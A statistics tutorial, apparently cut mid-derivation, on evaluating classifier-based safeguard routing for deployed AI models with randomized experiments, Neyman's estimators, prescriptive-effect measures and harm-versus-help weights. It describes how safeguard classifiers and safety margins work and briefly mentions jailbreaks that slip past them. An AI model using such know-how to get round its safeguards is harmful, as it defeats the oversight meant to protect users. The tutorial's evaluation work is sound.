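# Randomized evaluation of learned safeguard routing policies with Neyman's estimators and cross-fitting

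## Safeguard routing and Neyman's framework for experiments

Safeguard routing means deciding, for each request, whether a deployed AI system should apply an extra safeguard. A safeguard is anything a provider does to a single request to lower the risk of harm, such as blocking it, sending it for review or handing it to a less capable model. The rule for this decision is called a routing policy. It takes in what the provider knows about a request before answering it and returns 1 (apply the safeguard) or 0 (don't). The rule is usually learned, meaning that engineers train a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts inputs into categories, and use its output to make the decision.

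Whether such a rule does more good than harm is a causal question, and statisticians have a well-tested approach to such questions that goes back to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 paper on randomized experiments. Li and Imai (2024) showed in *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* that this approach also works for evaluating rules produced by machine learning, which statisticians call individualized treatment rules. They mention that such rules are spreading in business, medicine, politics and public policy. They do not mention AI safeguards, so everything below that connects their results to safeguards is an application they did not test.

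### The Claude Fable models

Anthropic runs a large and unusually well-documented system of this kind. On June 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It made Fable available to everyone, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and limited Mythos, which has some safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted organizations. The current pair, which Anthropic introduced in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), keeps that arrangement.

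Classifiers check every request a user sends to Fable. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they look for offensive cybersecurity techniques, a large fraction of "dual-use" biology questions (those that could serve good or bad ends), and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. When a classifier fires, the system usually performs a fallback, which means it re-runs the request on one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models in the same conversation and tells the user. Opus 5 handles flagged requests on biology, chemistry and language-model development, and Opus 4.8 handles those on cybersecurity.

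Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning are blocked without a fallback. Opus has its own safety systems, so it may also block a request that falls back to it. If a user turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation. Developers who use Fable through its programming interface have to set up fallbacks themselves. The classifiers check all of the model's input, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback.

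At launch, Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions had any fallback and that it had tuned the safeguards to be cautious. Three weeks later, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described a "safety margin", a band of probably benign requests that Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block. A wide margin means that fewer harmful requests slip through. It also limits the harm from many jailbreaks (prompts that get around a safeguard), because a narrow jailbreak often unlocks only something inside the margin, which was unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch and expected that to frustrate people.

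Anthropic later described where the margin falls for cybersecurity, sorting requests into four groups. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits. They should allow benign uses, such as debugging and patching, though they block some by mistake. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, fall in between. Anthropic blocks a large fraction of these even though it does not consider them very worrying. Anthropic can also change the width of the margin. It chose a wider one for the more capable Fable 5.1, while reporting fewer false positives (blocks the classifier was not meant to make) than Fable 5 had at launch.

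Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, announced an updated classifier. Staff had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from safeguarded content, to describe benign uses in detail and allow them. They took comments from experts inside and outside the company, built new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research content. In Anthropic's testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Someone asking about a lab result or a symptom should now usually get Fable's own answer, while questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

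### Other safeguard routers

OpenAI has built similar systems. Its *Cyber Safety* page describes classifier-based monitors that route high-risk cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic and acknowledged that it would sometimes reroute legitimate work. For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI changed the safeguard to an additional automated check on suspicious requests. Because the check takes time, users can choose to retry on a faster, weaker model instead of waiting.

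A safeguard does not have to route to a weaker model. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whatever model the person had picked. It said that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the routing works message by message and the switch is temporary. By October 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that the router was in use and that some of these conversations went to GPT-5 Instant so that help came faster.

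Researchers have also proposed routers. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, built RouteGuard, in which a first model reads a conversation and either lets it through or passes it to one or more specialist classifiers, for instance one for cyberattacks and one for physical harm. They evaluated it like most classifiers, by comparing its output with labels. On test data from the same sources as its training data, the largest version correctly distinguished safe from unsafe 89.2% of the time, about the same as the best single classifier they had fine-tuned for comparison. Its main advantage was in identifying the kind of violation.

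### What fallback rates and accuracy leave out

The two measures in use are how often a safeguard fires and how well its firing matches a set of labels. Both are useful, but neither shows whether people are better off with the routing than without it.

The 85% cut in biology fallbacks shows that the new classifier sends far fewer requests to Opus. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how the requests that now stay with Fable turn out, compared with how they would have turned out on Opus. An improvement seems very plausible for a question about a blood test. But a classifier that never fired would cut fallbacks by 100%, so a drop in fallbacks doesn't by itself show an improvement.

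Accuracy has a different problem, because a label describes the request and doesn't measure what the safeguard does to it. For example, in an episode from June 2026, Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Yet in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. The new classifier is very accurate on these requests, but it is much less clear how much it lowers the risk from them, since Opus 4.8 could supply the same thing unless its own safeguards step in. The classifier also has a real drawback, since Anthropic said it flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

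Conversely, a false positive may do the user almost no harm if Opus answers just as well. In *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the newsletter The Batch collected results from outside testers of Fable 5. One of them, the firm Vals AI, scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and at 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The two scores differed because flagged questions were handled differently, while the classifiers, the flags and therefore the fallback rate were the same.

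Even these figures don't show how Fable would have done on the flagged questions without the safeguards, which is the comparison that matters most. This omission is easy to miss in a second result from the same article. On Agents' Last Exam, a test made of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled by itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The 5.2-point gap may not be the effect of the safeguards, because the classifiers chose which tasks to divert by subject matter, and the published numbers don't show whether those tasks were harder or easier than the rest. If they were harder, Fable might have passed only 15% of them, and the fallback would not have lowered the pass rate. If they were easier, Fable might have passed 30%, and the fallback would have lowered the pass rate on them by 12.4 points, more than double the observed gap.

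A company with access to both models can learn a good deal by running them on the same benchmark question and comparing the answers. Running both on a live request also gives two answers, but the company still observes only one outcome. The outcome that matters is whether the user then finishes the task, gives up, or does some damage with the answer, and that happens only once, after one of the two routing decisions.

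### Potential outcomes

Neyman's paper supplied a notation for exactly this difficulty. Number the requests 1 to n. Request i has two potential outcomes: Yᵢ(1), the outcome it would have with the safeguard, and Yᵢ(0), the outcome it would have without. Higher is better. The outcome might be a reviewer's score that counts both the help the user got and any harm that followed. Let Tᵢ be 1 if the system applies the safeguard to request i and 0 if it doesn't. Then the outcome that actually occurs is

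Yᵢ = TᵢYᵢ(1) + (1 − Tᵢ)Yᵢ(0)

and the other one stays unknown for good. The effect of the safeguard on request i is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), so nobody ever observes the effect on any single request. An average over many requests is a more reachable target. The average treatment effect in a sample of n requests is

τ = (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

An invented example with four requests, scored from 0 to 10, makes this concrete. It shows both columns, which in practice no one could.

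| Request | With safeguard, Y(1) | Without, Y(0) | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Explain a lab result | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| 2. Debug a network script | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| 3. Virology homework | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| 4. An attacker's exploit | 7 | 2 | +5 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | −1 |

Applying this safeguard to every request lowers the outcome by one point on average, although it raises the outcome for the last request by five points. The reason to have a routing policy is that the safeguard's effect varies between requests.

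Now suppose a classifier flags requests 3 and 4, and the system applies the safeguard only to those two. The flagged requests score 5 and 7, an average of 6, while the others both score 8. From these averages, the safeguard appears to lower scores by two points. It actually raised the average of the flagged requests by two points (the effects were −1 and +5). The comparison has the wrong sign because the flagged requests would have scored lower than the others even without the safeguard. The gap between 22.8% and 17.6% on Agents' Last Exam is the same kind of comparison, and collecting more log data would not fix it.

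### What randomization buys

The remedy is to let chance decide which requests get the safeguard. Suppose a provider has n requests, applies the safeguard to n₁ of them picked at random and leaves the other n₀ = n − n₁ without it. The estimate is the average outcome in the first group minus the average outcome in the second:

τ̂ = (1/n₁) Σ TᵢYᵢ − (1/n₀) Σ (1 − Tᵢ)Yᵢ

This is the difference-in-means estimator. Neyman proved that it is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible random draws is exactly τ. Every request has the same chance, n₁/n, of landing in the safeguard group, so the expected value of the first term is (1/n₁) Σ (n₁/n)Yᵢ(1). This simplifies to (1/n) Σ Yᵢ(1), the average over all n requests of the outcome with the safeguard. By the same argument, the expected value of the second term is the average outcome without it. The proof doesn't depend on the values of the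 outcomes or on how they relate to the content of the requests. Neyman treated the potential outcomes as fixed numbers, so only the draw varies.

With four requests one can check this by hand. There are six ways to give the safeguard to two of them:

| Requests given the safeguard | Their average | Average of the other two | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
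| 1 and 4 | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 2 and 4 | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 8 | −2 |

The six estimates average −1, the true effect. The last row is the classifier's choice from before and gives the same estimate of −2. The classifier makes that choice every time, but randomization produces it only one time in six, and the estimates in the other rows offset its error.

Any single experiment produces only one of these rows, so the provider also needs to know how far off it might be. Neyman worked out the variance of the estimate over the possible draws, which in the notation of Li and Imai is

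V(τ̂) = (1/n) [ (n₀/n₁)S₁² + (n₁/n₀)S₀² + 2S₀₁ ]

S₁² is the variance of the outcomes with the safeguard across the n requests, S₀² is the variance of the outcomes without it, and S₀₁ is the covariance between the two, which measures whether requests that do well under one decision also do well under the other. The safeguard group gives an estimate of S₁², and the other group gives one of S₀². The covariance cannot be estimated because there are no requests for which both outcomes are known.

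Neyman's way out was a bound. Twice the covariance can never exceed S₁² + S₀², and putting that in its place gives

V(τ̂) ≤ S₁²/n₁ + S₀²/n₀

The data do allow an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side. A provider who uses it will tend to overstate the uncertainty, which is safer than understating it.

In the four-request example, the true variance is 2/3, as the six rows confirm, and the bound is 16/3, eight times as large. The gap between them always equals the variance of the individual effects divided by n, so it would vanish if the safeguard changed every outcome by the same amount. It is wide in the example because the effects run from −5 to +5. Safeguard routing is based on the idea that a safeguard helps on some requests and hurts on others, so the bound is loosest in the cases people care about.

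For a sense of scale, imagine that a provider takes 10,000 requests from its safety margin, applies the fallback to a random half, and records only whether each user completed the task. Say 60% do so with the fallback and 65% without. The estimated effect is −5 percentage points. For a yes-or-no outcome the variance is the success rate times the failure rate, so the bound comes to (0.60 × 0.40)/5,000 + (0.65 × 0.35)/5,000. Its square root is just under one percentage point. With samples this large the usual 95% interval is about two of those either way, roughly −7 to −3. (These numbers are made up, and task completion captures only the benefit side of the ledger.)

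### From a sample to a population

All of this applies only to the n requests in the experiment, but a provider mostly wants to know about future traffic. Later statisticians therefore extended Neyman's argument by treating the n requests as a random sample from an infinitely large population. The target then becomes the average effect in that population, E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

The estimator does not change and it remains unbiased. Averaged over the random draw, it equals the effect in the sample, and averaged over all possible samples, the effect in the sample equals the effect in the population. Its variance now has two sources, the draw and the sampling, and the total comes out simpler than before:

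V(τ̂) = σ₁²/n₁ + σ₀²/n₀

Here σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the two potential outcomes in the population. The formula has the same form as Neyman's bound, but here it is exact, because sampling adds variance equal to the variance of the individual effects divided by n, which is the amount by which the bound was too large. So the calculation that was too conservative for the 10,000 requests at hand is correct for the population they came from, even when the effects are uneven.

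Li and Imai call the combination of random assignment of the safeguard and random sampling of requests Neyman's repeated-sampling framework. All uncertainty in the framework comes from these two operations, which we can describe exactly. It needs no model of how outcomes depend on a request's content.

### The three assumptions

The framework rests on three assumptions, which Li and Imai state for units in general. In the language of requests they are as follows.

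1. No interference between requests. The outcome of a request depends on whether the system applies the safeguard to that request, and not on what the system does with any other request. Neyman left this one unstated. The statistician Donald Rubin later pointed out that the notation presupposes it, because writing Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0) allows each request only two possible outcomes. If the treatment of other requests mattered, request i would need a separate potential outcome for every pattern of decisions across all n of them.

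2. Complete randomization. The provider fixes n₁, the number of requests that will get the safeguard, and then every possible set of n₁ requests has the same probability of being the chosen one. With two out of four, each of the six sets has probability 1/6. The choice can't depend on the content of the request, on the user, on the classifier's score or on how the request would have turned out. (Tossing a separate coin for each request is a close relative, but then n₁ itself varies from one experiment to the next.)

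3. Random sampling. Each request comes with its two potential outcomes and with X, the information available before anyone answers it: the text, the attached files, perhaps the account's history. The assumption is that these bundles are independent draws from a single population. Knowing one request in the sample gives no information about the next, and all of them come from the same source.

The first two are enough for Neyman's original results about the requests in the experiment. The third carries those results over to the population.

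None of the three assumptions concerns the classifier. When Li and Imai move from a single treatment to a rule f that maps X to 0 or 1, they assume nothing about how the rule was built or how accurate it is, and they allow it to be a simple rule of thumb. A provider can therefore test a routing policy this way without first trusting its scores, its training labels or the people who tuned its safety margin.

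## Measuring how good a routing policy is

The most direct measure of a routing policy is the average outcome if the policy decided every request. Statisticians call this the policy value, or the population average value (PAV):

Value(f) = E[Y(f(X))]

For each request, f(X) selects the potential outcome Y(1) if the policy flags the request and Y(0) if it doesn't. The classifier in the four-request example flagged requests 3 and 4, so its value is the average of 8, 8, 5 and 7, which is 7. This is better than never applying the safeguard, which gives 6, or always applying it, which gives 5.

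### The prescriptive effect

A policy can have a high value without choosing well. If a safeguard helps on most requests, flagging a lot of them on any grounds at all will raise the average. Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, the earlier paper behind much of the theory, therefore compared a rule with a lottery that treats the same share of units. Let p_f be the share of requests that policy f flags. The population average prescriptive effect, or PAPE, is

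PAPE(f) = E[Y(f(X))] − p_f E[Y(1)] − (1 − p_f) E[Y(0)]

In the four-request example, applying the safeguard to a random half gives 5.5 on average, so the PAPE is 1.5.

A little algebra turns this into something easier to interpret. Write D for the effect Y(1) − Y(0). The outcome under the policy is Y(0) + f(X)D, because the effect is added only when f(X) is 1. Its average is E[Y(0)] + E[f(X)D]. The lottery ignores the content of the request, so its average is E[Y(0)] + p_f E[D]. Since p_f is just E[f(X)], subtracting the second from the first leaves

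PAPE(f) = E[f(X)D] − E[f(X)]E[D] = Cov(f(X), Y(1) − Y(0))

So the PAPE is the covariance between the flag and the effect of the safeguard, which is how Li and Imai explain the measure. It is positive when the policy tends to flag the requests that the safeguard helps most. It is zero when the safeguard has the same average effect on flagged requests as on the rest, which can happen even if every flag matches its label. The PAPE also equals p_f times the difference between the average effect on flagged requests and the average effect on all requests. In the four-request example, that is ½ × (2 − (−1)), again 1.5.

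When outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the PAPE is between −0.5 and 0.5. For a policy that flags a share p of requests, its maximum is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for a policy that flags half of all requests and 0.095 for one that flags 5%. A safeguard that rarely flags requests will therefore have a small PAPE even if its classifier is excellent.

The PAPE also depends on how much the safeguard changes outcomes, so even perfect targeting gives a PAPE near zero if the safeguard has little effect. Bouvier, Peyrot and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the influence of treatment-effect heterogeneity on discrimination*, computed it for 20 invented distributions of treatment effects, assuming that the rule knew every patient's expected effect exactly. On a scale doubled to run from −1 to 1, the results ranged from 0.010 to 0.961, and they were low wherever the effects clustered near zero. Dividing the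 PAPE by the standard deviations of the flag and the effect would give a correlation, which doesn't depend on the size of the effects. But no experiment can estimate that correlation, because calculating the standard deviation of individual effects requires seeing both outcomes for the same request.

### Where value and PAPE mislead

Imai and Li illustrated a case in which a rule's value is misleading. To take invented numbers, suppose the average outcome is 0.50 without a treatment and 0.80 with it. A lottery that treats 20% of people then scores 0.56, and one that treats 80% scores 0.74. A selective rule treats 20% and scores 0.62, while a broad rule treats 80% and scores 0.70. The broad rule has the higher value, but it picks people worse than a lottery would, scoring 0.04 below the lottery that treats the same share. The selective rule scores 0.06 above its lottery.

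Imai and Li encountered the limiting case, a rule that treats everyone, in data from Project STAR, a Tennessee experiment that put some kindergarten children in small classes. They trained several algorithms to choose which children should get a small class. For reading scores, one algorithm chose a small class for every child in the test data. This was a sensible recommendation, since small classes raised reading scores by about 6.8 points on average across the full data. But the rule's PAPE was exactly zero, because the PAPE compares a rule with treating the same share of children at random, and the two are identical when every child is treated.

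PAPE has the opposite weakness. It compares each policy with treating the same share of people at random, so two policies that flag very different shares are measured against very different baselines. The broad rule above has a PAPE of −0.04 and the selective rule has one of +0.06, yet people do better under the broad rule. If the treatment has no drawbacks beyond what the outcome already counts, ranking the two by PAPE picks the wrong one. Treating everyone would be better still, with a value of 0.80. Li and Imai advise against comparing PAPEs in such cases and recommend comparing values at the same share treated.

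### An invented population

Safeguards add a complication, because they may do harm on average. The following population is invented, with outcomes scored from 0 to 1.

| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Without safeguard | With safeguard | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truly risky | 10% | 0.40 | 0.90 | +0.50 |
| Benign but risky-looking | 20% | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Ordinary | 70% | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
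| All requests | 100% | 0.885 | 0.825 | −0.06 |

The safeguard helps a lot on one request in ten and does a little harm on each of the other nine, and the total harm exceeds the total benefit. The same may be true of real safeguards wherever most traffic is benign. A provider can check whether a safeguard does more harm than good overall by using the difference-in-means estimate from a randomized experiment.

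Policy f flags all the risky requests and a quarter of the risky-looking benign ones. Policy g flags everything in both groups. Of two cruder policies used for comparison, the "wide" one flags everything g does plus half of ordinary traffic, and the "narrow" one flags a fifth of the risky requests and nothing else.

| Policy | Share flagged | Value | Lottery at that share | PAPE | Gain over never guarding |
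| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f | 15% | 0.925 | 0.876 | 0.049 | +0.040 |
| g | 30% | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.028 | +0.010 |
| Wide | 65% | 0.860 | 0.846 | 0.014 | −0.025 |
| Narrow | 2% | 0.895 | 0.884 | 0.011 | +0.010 |

Policy f has a higher value and a higher PAPE than g. The wide policy has a higher PAPE than the narrow one but a lower value, and the provider would do better to switch the wide policy off. It beats its lottery only because the lottery, which applies the safeguard to a random 65% of traffic, does very badly.

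Imai and Li define the PAPE on the assumption that the average effect is positive. If it is negative, they point out, the best random rule is to treat no one, and estimating the value is enough. For a safeguard like this one, "never guard" is therefore the comparison that matters. The last column of the table follows from the PAPE by a short formula:

Value(f) − E[Y(0)] = PAPE(f) + p_f E[D]

When E[D] is negative, the PAPE overstates the gain, and the overstatement grows with the share flagged. *Qini Curves for Multi-Armed Treatment Rules* (Sverdrup, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by defining a policy's value as its gain over giving everyone the control condition. In a plot of two treatments, it omits the lottery line for the one whose estimated average effect is negative.

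The PAPE is still useful for diagnosing a policy's problems. If the PAPE is positive but the gain is negative, as with the wide policy, the classifier is informative but its threshold is probably too low. Raising the threshold might make the gain positive. If the PAPE is zero or negative, the provider has no evidence that the classifier's flags are better than random ones.

### Comparing policies under the same cap

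Most safeguard classifiers produce a score, and the provider flags the requests above some threshold. This makes it possible to compare two classifiers at the same share flagged. Let s(X) be the score and p the largest share of requests that the provider is willing to flag. The threshold c_p is the lowest one that keeps the flagged share within p. Imai and Li define the PAPE at budget p as

PAPE_p(f) = E[Y(f(X, c_p))] − p E[Y(1)] − (1 − p) E[Y(0)]

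where f(X, c_p) is 1 if s(X) is above c_p and 0 otherwise. In Project STAR the cap made a large difference. One algorithm, a causal forest, recommended small classes for 78% of the children when the outcome was writing scores, with a PAPE of −0.70 points. Restricted to its top-ranked 20%, the same algorithm reached +2.98, about two and a half standard errors above zero. It was poor at deciding whom to leave out but good at finding the children who gained most.

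The score can measure risk instead of the effect of the treatment. Hospitals rank patients for liver transplants by an index of how sick they are, and a safeguard classifier usually estimates how likely a request is to be misuse. But the riskiest cases may not benefit most from treatment. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, give the example of patients who are too sick for a treatment to help them. The equivalent for a safeguard is a dangerous request that the weaker model would answer as fully as the stronger one.

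For two policies under the same cap, the difference in PAPE is called the PAPD:

PAPD_p(f, g) = E[Y(f(X, c_p(f)))] − E[Y(g(X, c_p(g)))]

Both policies are now compared with the same lottery, so it cancels and leaves the difference between their values. A negative average effect therefore isn't a problem here. Suppose that, in the invented population, g's classifier can't distinguish risky requests from risky-looking ones. Under a 15% cap, g flags half of each group and has a value of 0.890. Policy f already flags exactly 15%, so its value stays at 0.925 and the PAPD is 0.925 − 0.890 = 0.035.

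Imai and Li introduced the cap with expensive treatments in mind. For a safeguard, a cap makes sense if flags use up something scarce that the outcome doesn't record, such as human reviewers' time. But if Y already includes the help that users lose, a provider that also caps the flagged share to protect users counts that loss twice.

A single cap may be an arbitrary choice, so Imai and Li also average over all of them. Plot the policy's value against p, from 0 to 100%. The curve goes flat at the share the policy would flag with no cap, since a larger allowance then changes nothing. The area under this curve minus the area under the lottery's straight line is the area under the prescriptive effect curve, or AUPEC:

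AUPEC(f) = ∫₀¹ E[Y(f(X, c_q))] dp − ½(E[Y(0)] + E[Y(1)]), where q is the smaller of p and p_f

If the curves for f and g rise linearly and then go flat, f has an AUPEC of 0.067 and g has one of 0.039. A policy that never flags anything still gets 0.030, because the lottery line slopes downward and a flat line stays above it. Measured against never guarding instead of the lottery line, the areas for f and g are 0.037 and less than 0.009. Imai and Li also offer a normalized version that divides by the average effect. Because the average effect is negative here, the sign reverses and f would score about −1.1.

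The AUPEC generalizes the Qini coefficient, which marketers use to judge whom to target with an advertisement. The Qini coefficient is the same area, except that its curve has no flat part and continues until everyone is treated. Imai and Li consider that reasonable when the treatment can be assumed never to do harm, but this assumption rarely holds for a safeguard. If policy f had to keep flagging, first the remaining risky-looking requests and then ordinary ones, its area would shrink from 0.067 to 0.019, entirely because of flags that f would never make.

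Providers often have more than one safeguard, and the Qini curve can be extended to cover several. In simulated data with two treatments and a fixed budget, Sverdrup and colleagues found gains of 0.54 and 0.60 from using either treatment alone, and 0.75 when they could choose between the treatments for each unit. They did not study safeguards, but routing some requests to review and others to a weaker model might bring a similar benefit.

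### Weighing harm against lost help

Everything so far treats Y as given. For a safeguard, Y has to combine the harm that a request leads to and the help that the user gets, and somebody has to decide how much one counts against the other. The simplest combination is

Y = help − w × harm

where w is the weight on harm. In the invented population, assume that the gain on risky requests consists entirely of prevented harm and the loss on other requests entirely of lost help, and let w = 1 stand for the scores as given.

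| Policy | Harm prevented | Help lost | Net gain, w = ½ | w = 1 | w = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f | 0.050 | 0.010 | +0.015 | +0.040 | +0.090 |
| g | 0.050 | 0.040 | −0.015 | +0.010 | +0.060 |
| Wide | 0.050 | 0.075 | −0.050 | −0.025 | +0.025 |
| Narrow | 0.010 | 0 | +0.005 | +0.010 | +0.020 |

With a weight of w = 1, g and the narrow policy score the same, although g prevents five times as much harm. At w = 0.5, g is worse than having no safeguard, and at w = 2, even the wide policy is better than having none.

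Policy f scores 0.030 higher than g at every weight w, because both prevent the same harm and f loses less help. This depends on the risky-looking requests all being benign. Suppose one in a hundred of them is a disguised attack, as harmful as the typical risky request, and that the safeguard would stop it. For every hundred of these requests that g flags and f lets through, g loses 99 × 0.20 = 19.8 in help and prevents 0.50w in harm. Policy g then scores higher than f once w exceeds about 40. If only one in a thousand is an attack, that threshold rises to about 400.

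Whether 40 is a high weight depends on the harm. Anthropic accepted many false positives from Fable 5's first biology classifier because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. That implies a very large w, although Anthropic did not publish one. A weight of 40 would be far too high for a safeguard against mildly rude replies.

Vickers, Kattan and Sargent (2007), in *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials*, find such a weight by asking what is the smallest reduction in risk that would persuade a patient to accept a treatment. A patient whose threshold is five percentage points in effect considers the bad event 20 times worse than the treatment. If T is this threshold, the net benefit of a strategy is the reduction in the event rate minus T times the share of patients treated.

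In their made-up example, giving everyone chemotherapy cuts deaths from 40% to 35%, and giving it only to the 65% of patients selected by a prediction model cuts deaths to 35.5%. At T = 5%, using the model has the higher net benefit, 4.5% − 3.25% = 1.25%, compared with 5% − 5% = 0 for treating everyone. At T = 1%, if the model made the same recommendations, treating everyone would have the higher net benefit, 4% compared with 3.85%. They found that the better choice also depended on T in real trials of chemotherapy for colorectal cancer. Using their model would help patients with intermediate thresholds, but patients with very low or very high thresholds would on average be worse off.

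A weight of this kind can't express some moral views. A provider might hold that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so a user misled by the weaker model counts for more if the stronger model would have answered correctly than if it would have misled them too. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) studies preferences like this, using the medical principle "do no harm" as its example. Such a preference depends on both potential outcomes of the same request, so even a perfect experiment can only bound the expected score. A weight like w avoids this problem because it applies to the outcomes that actually occur.

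### Reporting harm and help separately

Some evaluations build the weight into a formula, where it is easy to overlook. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), which tests guardrails for AI agents, takes the harmonic mean of an agent's score on benign tasks and one minus its score on harmful tasks. An agent that scores 0.9 on benign tasks and 0.3 on harmful ones gets about 0.79, and so does an agent that scores 0.7 and 0.1. Few providers would consider those two agents equally good. The formula also ignores how common harmful tasks are in real use.

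Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, reported errors on harmful and benign prompts separately. They tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no judgment, as a filter in front of a small language model. Without the filter, the language model answered 73.2% of harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of benign ones. With a filter that blocked every prompt scoring above a single threshold, these rates were 2.4% and 10.8%. A tiered version, which let the model answer borderline prompts and then checked the answers, gave 5.6% and 4.0%, so it let through more harmful prompts than the single threshold but refused fewer benign ones.

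Readers can use the two published rates to work out which filter suits their own traffic, which they couldn't do from a single combined score on the test set. The single threshold prevents an extra 3.2 harmful answers per hundred harmful prompts and causes an extra 6.8 refusals per hundred benign prompts. About three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, and on that mix the single threshold is the better choice if a harmful answer is at least three-quarters as bad as a refusal. If 1% of traffic were harmful, a harmful answer would have to be about 210 times as bad as a refusal.

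Holding one rate fixed is another way to compare the two filters without choosing a weight. Cognetti and Krishnamachari retuned both filters to refuse the same share of benign prompts. The tiered version then did slightly better on the tuning data, but not consistently on held-out prompts.

There is also a mathematical reason to report the two sides separately. Harm and help are each an outcome in their own right, so a policy has a value for each, and the same experiment can estimate both. The combined value for any w is then the value for help minus w times the value for harm. A reader who has the two values can calculate the combined score for every possible weight, whereas nobody can recover the two values from one combined score. (For the margin of error on a combined score, the reader also needs the covariance between the two estimates.)

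Published figures can cover only one kind of error. When Anthropic announced the 85% cut in biology fallbacks, it gave no matching figure for missed harmful requests. If those misses carry as much weight as Anthropic's launch decision implied, a small increase in them could outweigh a large gain in convenience, so the 85% figure alone doesn't show that the policy improved overall.

Even with separate reporting, a provider still has to choose which policy to launch, and it could pick the weight after seeing which one favors the policy it already likes. Fixing a range of weights before the experiment is safer. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, set seven ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9, for how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other. A safeguard would need a much wider range. The exact weight doesn't matter if the same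 policy wins across the whole range. But if the winner changes at a weight of 40, the people responsible for the launch have to decide whether the harm is more than 40 times as bad as it was scored.

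## Estimating a fixed policy's performance from randomized requests

Suppose a provider has fixed a routing policy, including its threshold. The provider then takes n new requests, applies the safeguard to n₁ of them chosen at random, and leaves the other n₀ unguarded. Afterwards the provider runs the policy on all n requests and records which ones it flags. The provider can estimate the policy's value from the flags and the outcomes, even though the policy didn't determine which requests got the safeguard.

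### The value estimator

The useful requests are those for which the draw happened to make the same decision as the policy. Li and Imai estimate the value by adding up their outcomes:

v̂(f) = (1/n₁) Σ TᵢYᵢf(Xᵢ) + (1/n₀) Σ (1 − Tᵢ)Yᵢ(1 − f(Xᵢ))

The first sum covers guarded requests that the policy flags, and the second covers unguarded requests that it doesn't flag. The estimator divides each sum by the size of its whole group, not by the number of matching requests.

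This estimator is unbiased by the same argument as the difference in means. Averaged over all possible random assignments, the first term is (1/n) Σ f(Xᵢ)Yᵢ(1) and the second is (1/n) Σ (1 − f(Xᵢ))Yᵢ(0). Their sum is (1/n) Σ Yᵢ(f(Xᵢ)), the average outcome in the sample if the policy had decided every request. Because the requests are a random sample, the expected value of this average is E[Y(f(X))].

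To continue with the invented population, treat each score as the chance of a good outcome, so that every request turns out either good (1) or bad (0). An experiment with 1,000 guarded and 1,000 unguarded requests that came out exactly as expected would give these counts for policy f:

| | Flagged by f | Not flagged by f |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guarded | 125 good of 150 | 700 good of 850 |
| Unguarded | 85 good of 150 | 800 good of 850 |

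The estimate is 125/1,000 + 800/1,000 = 0.925, which is the true value. The rule differs from never guarding only on flagged requests, so from the same table, its gain over never guarding is 125/1,000 − 85/1,000 = 0.040.

For the variance, write A for f(X)Y(1) and B for (1 − f(X))Y(0). The estimate is the average of A in the guarded group plus the average of B in the unguarded group. Neyman's result for two group averages then applies directly:

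V(v̂) = Var(A)/n₁ + Var(B)/n₀

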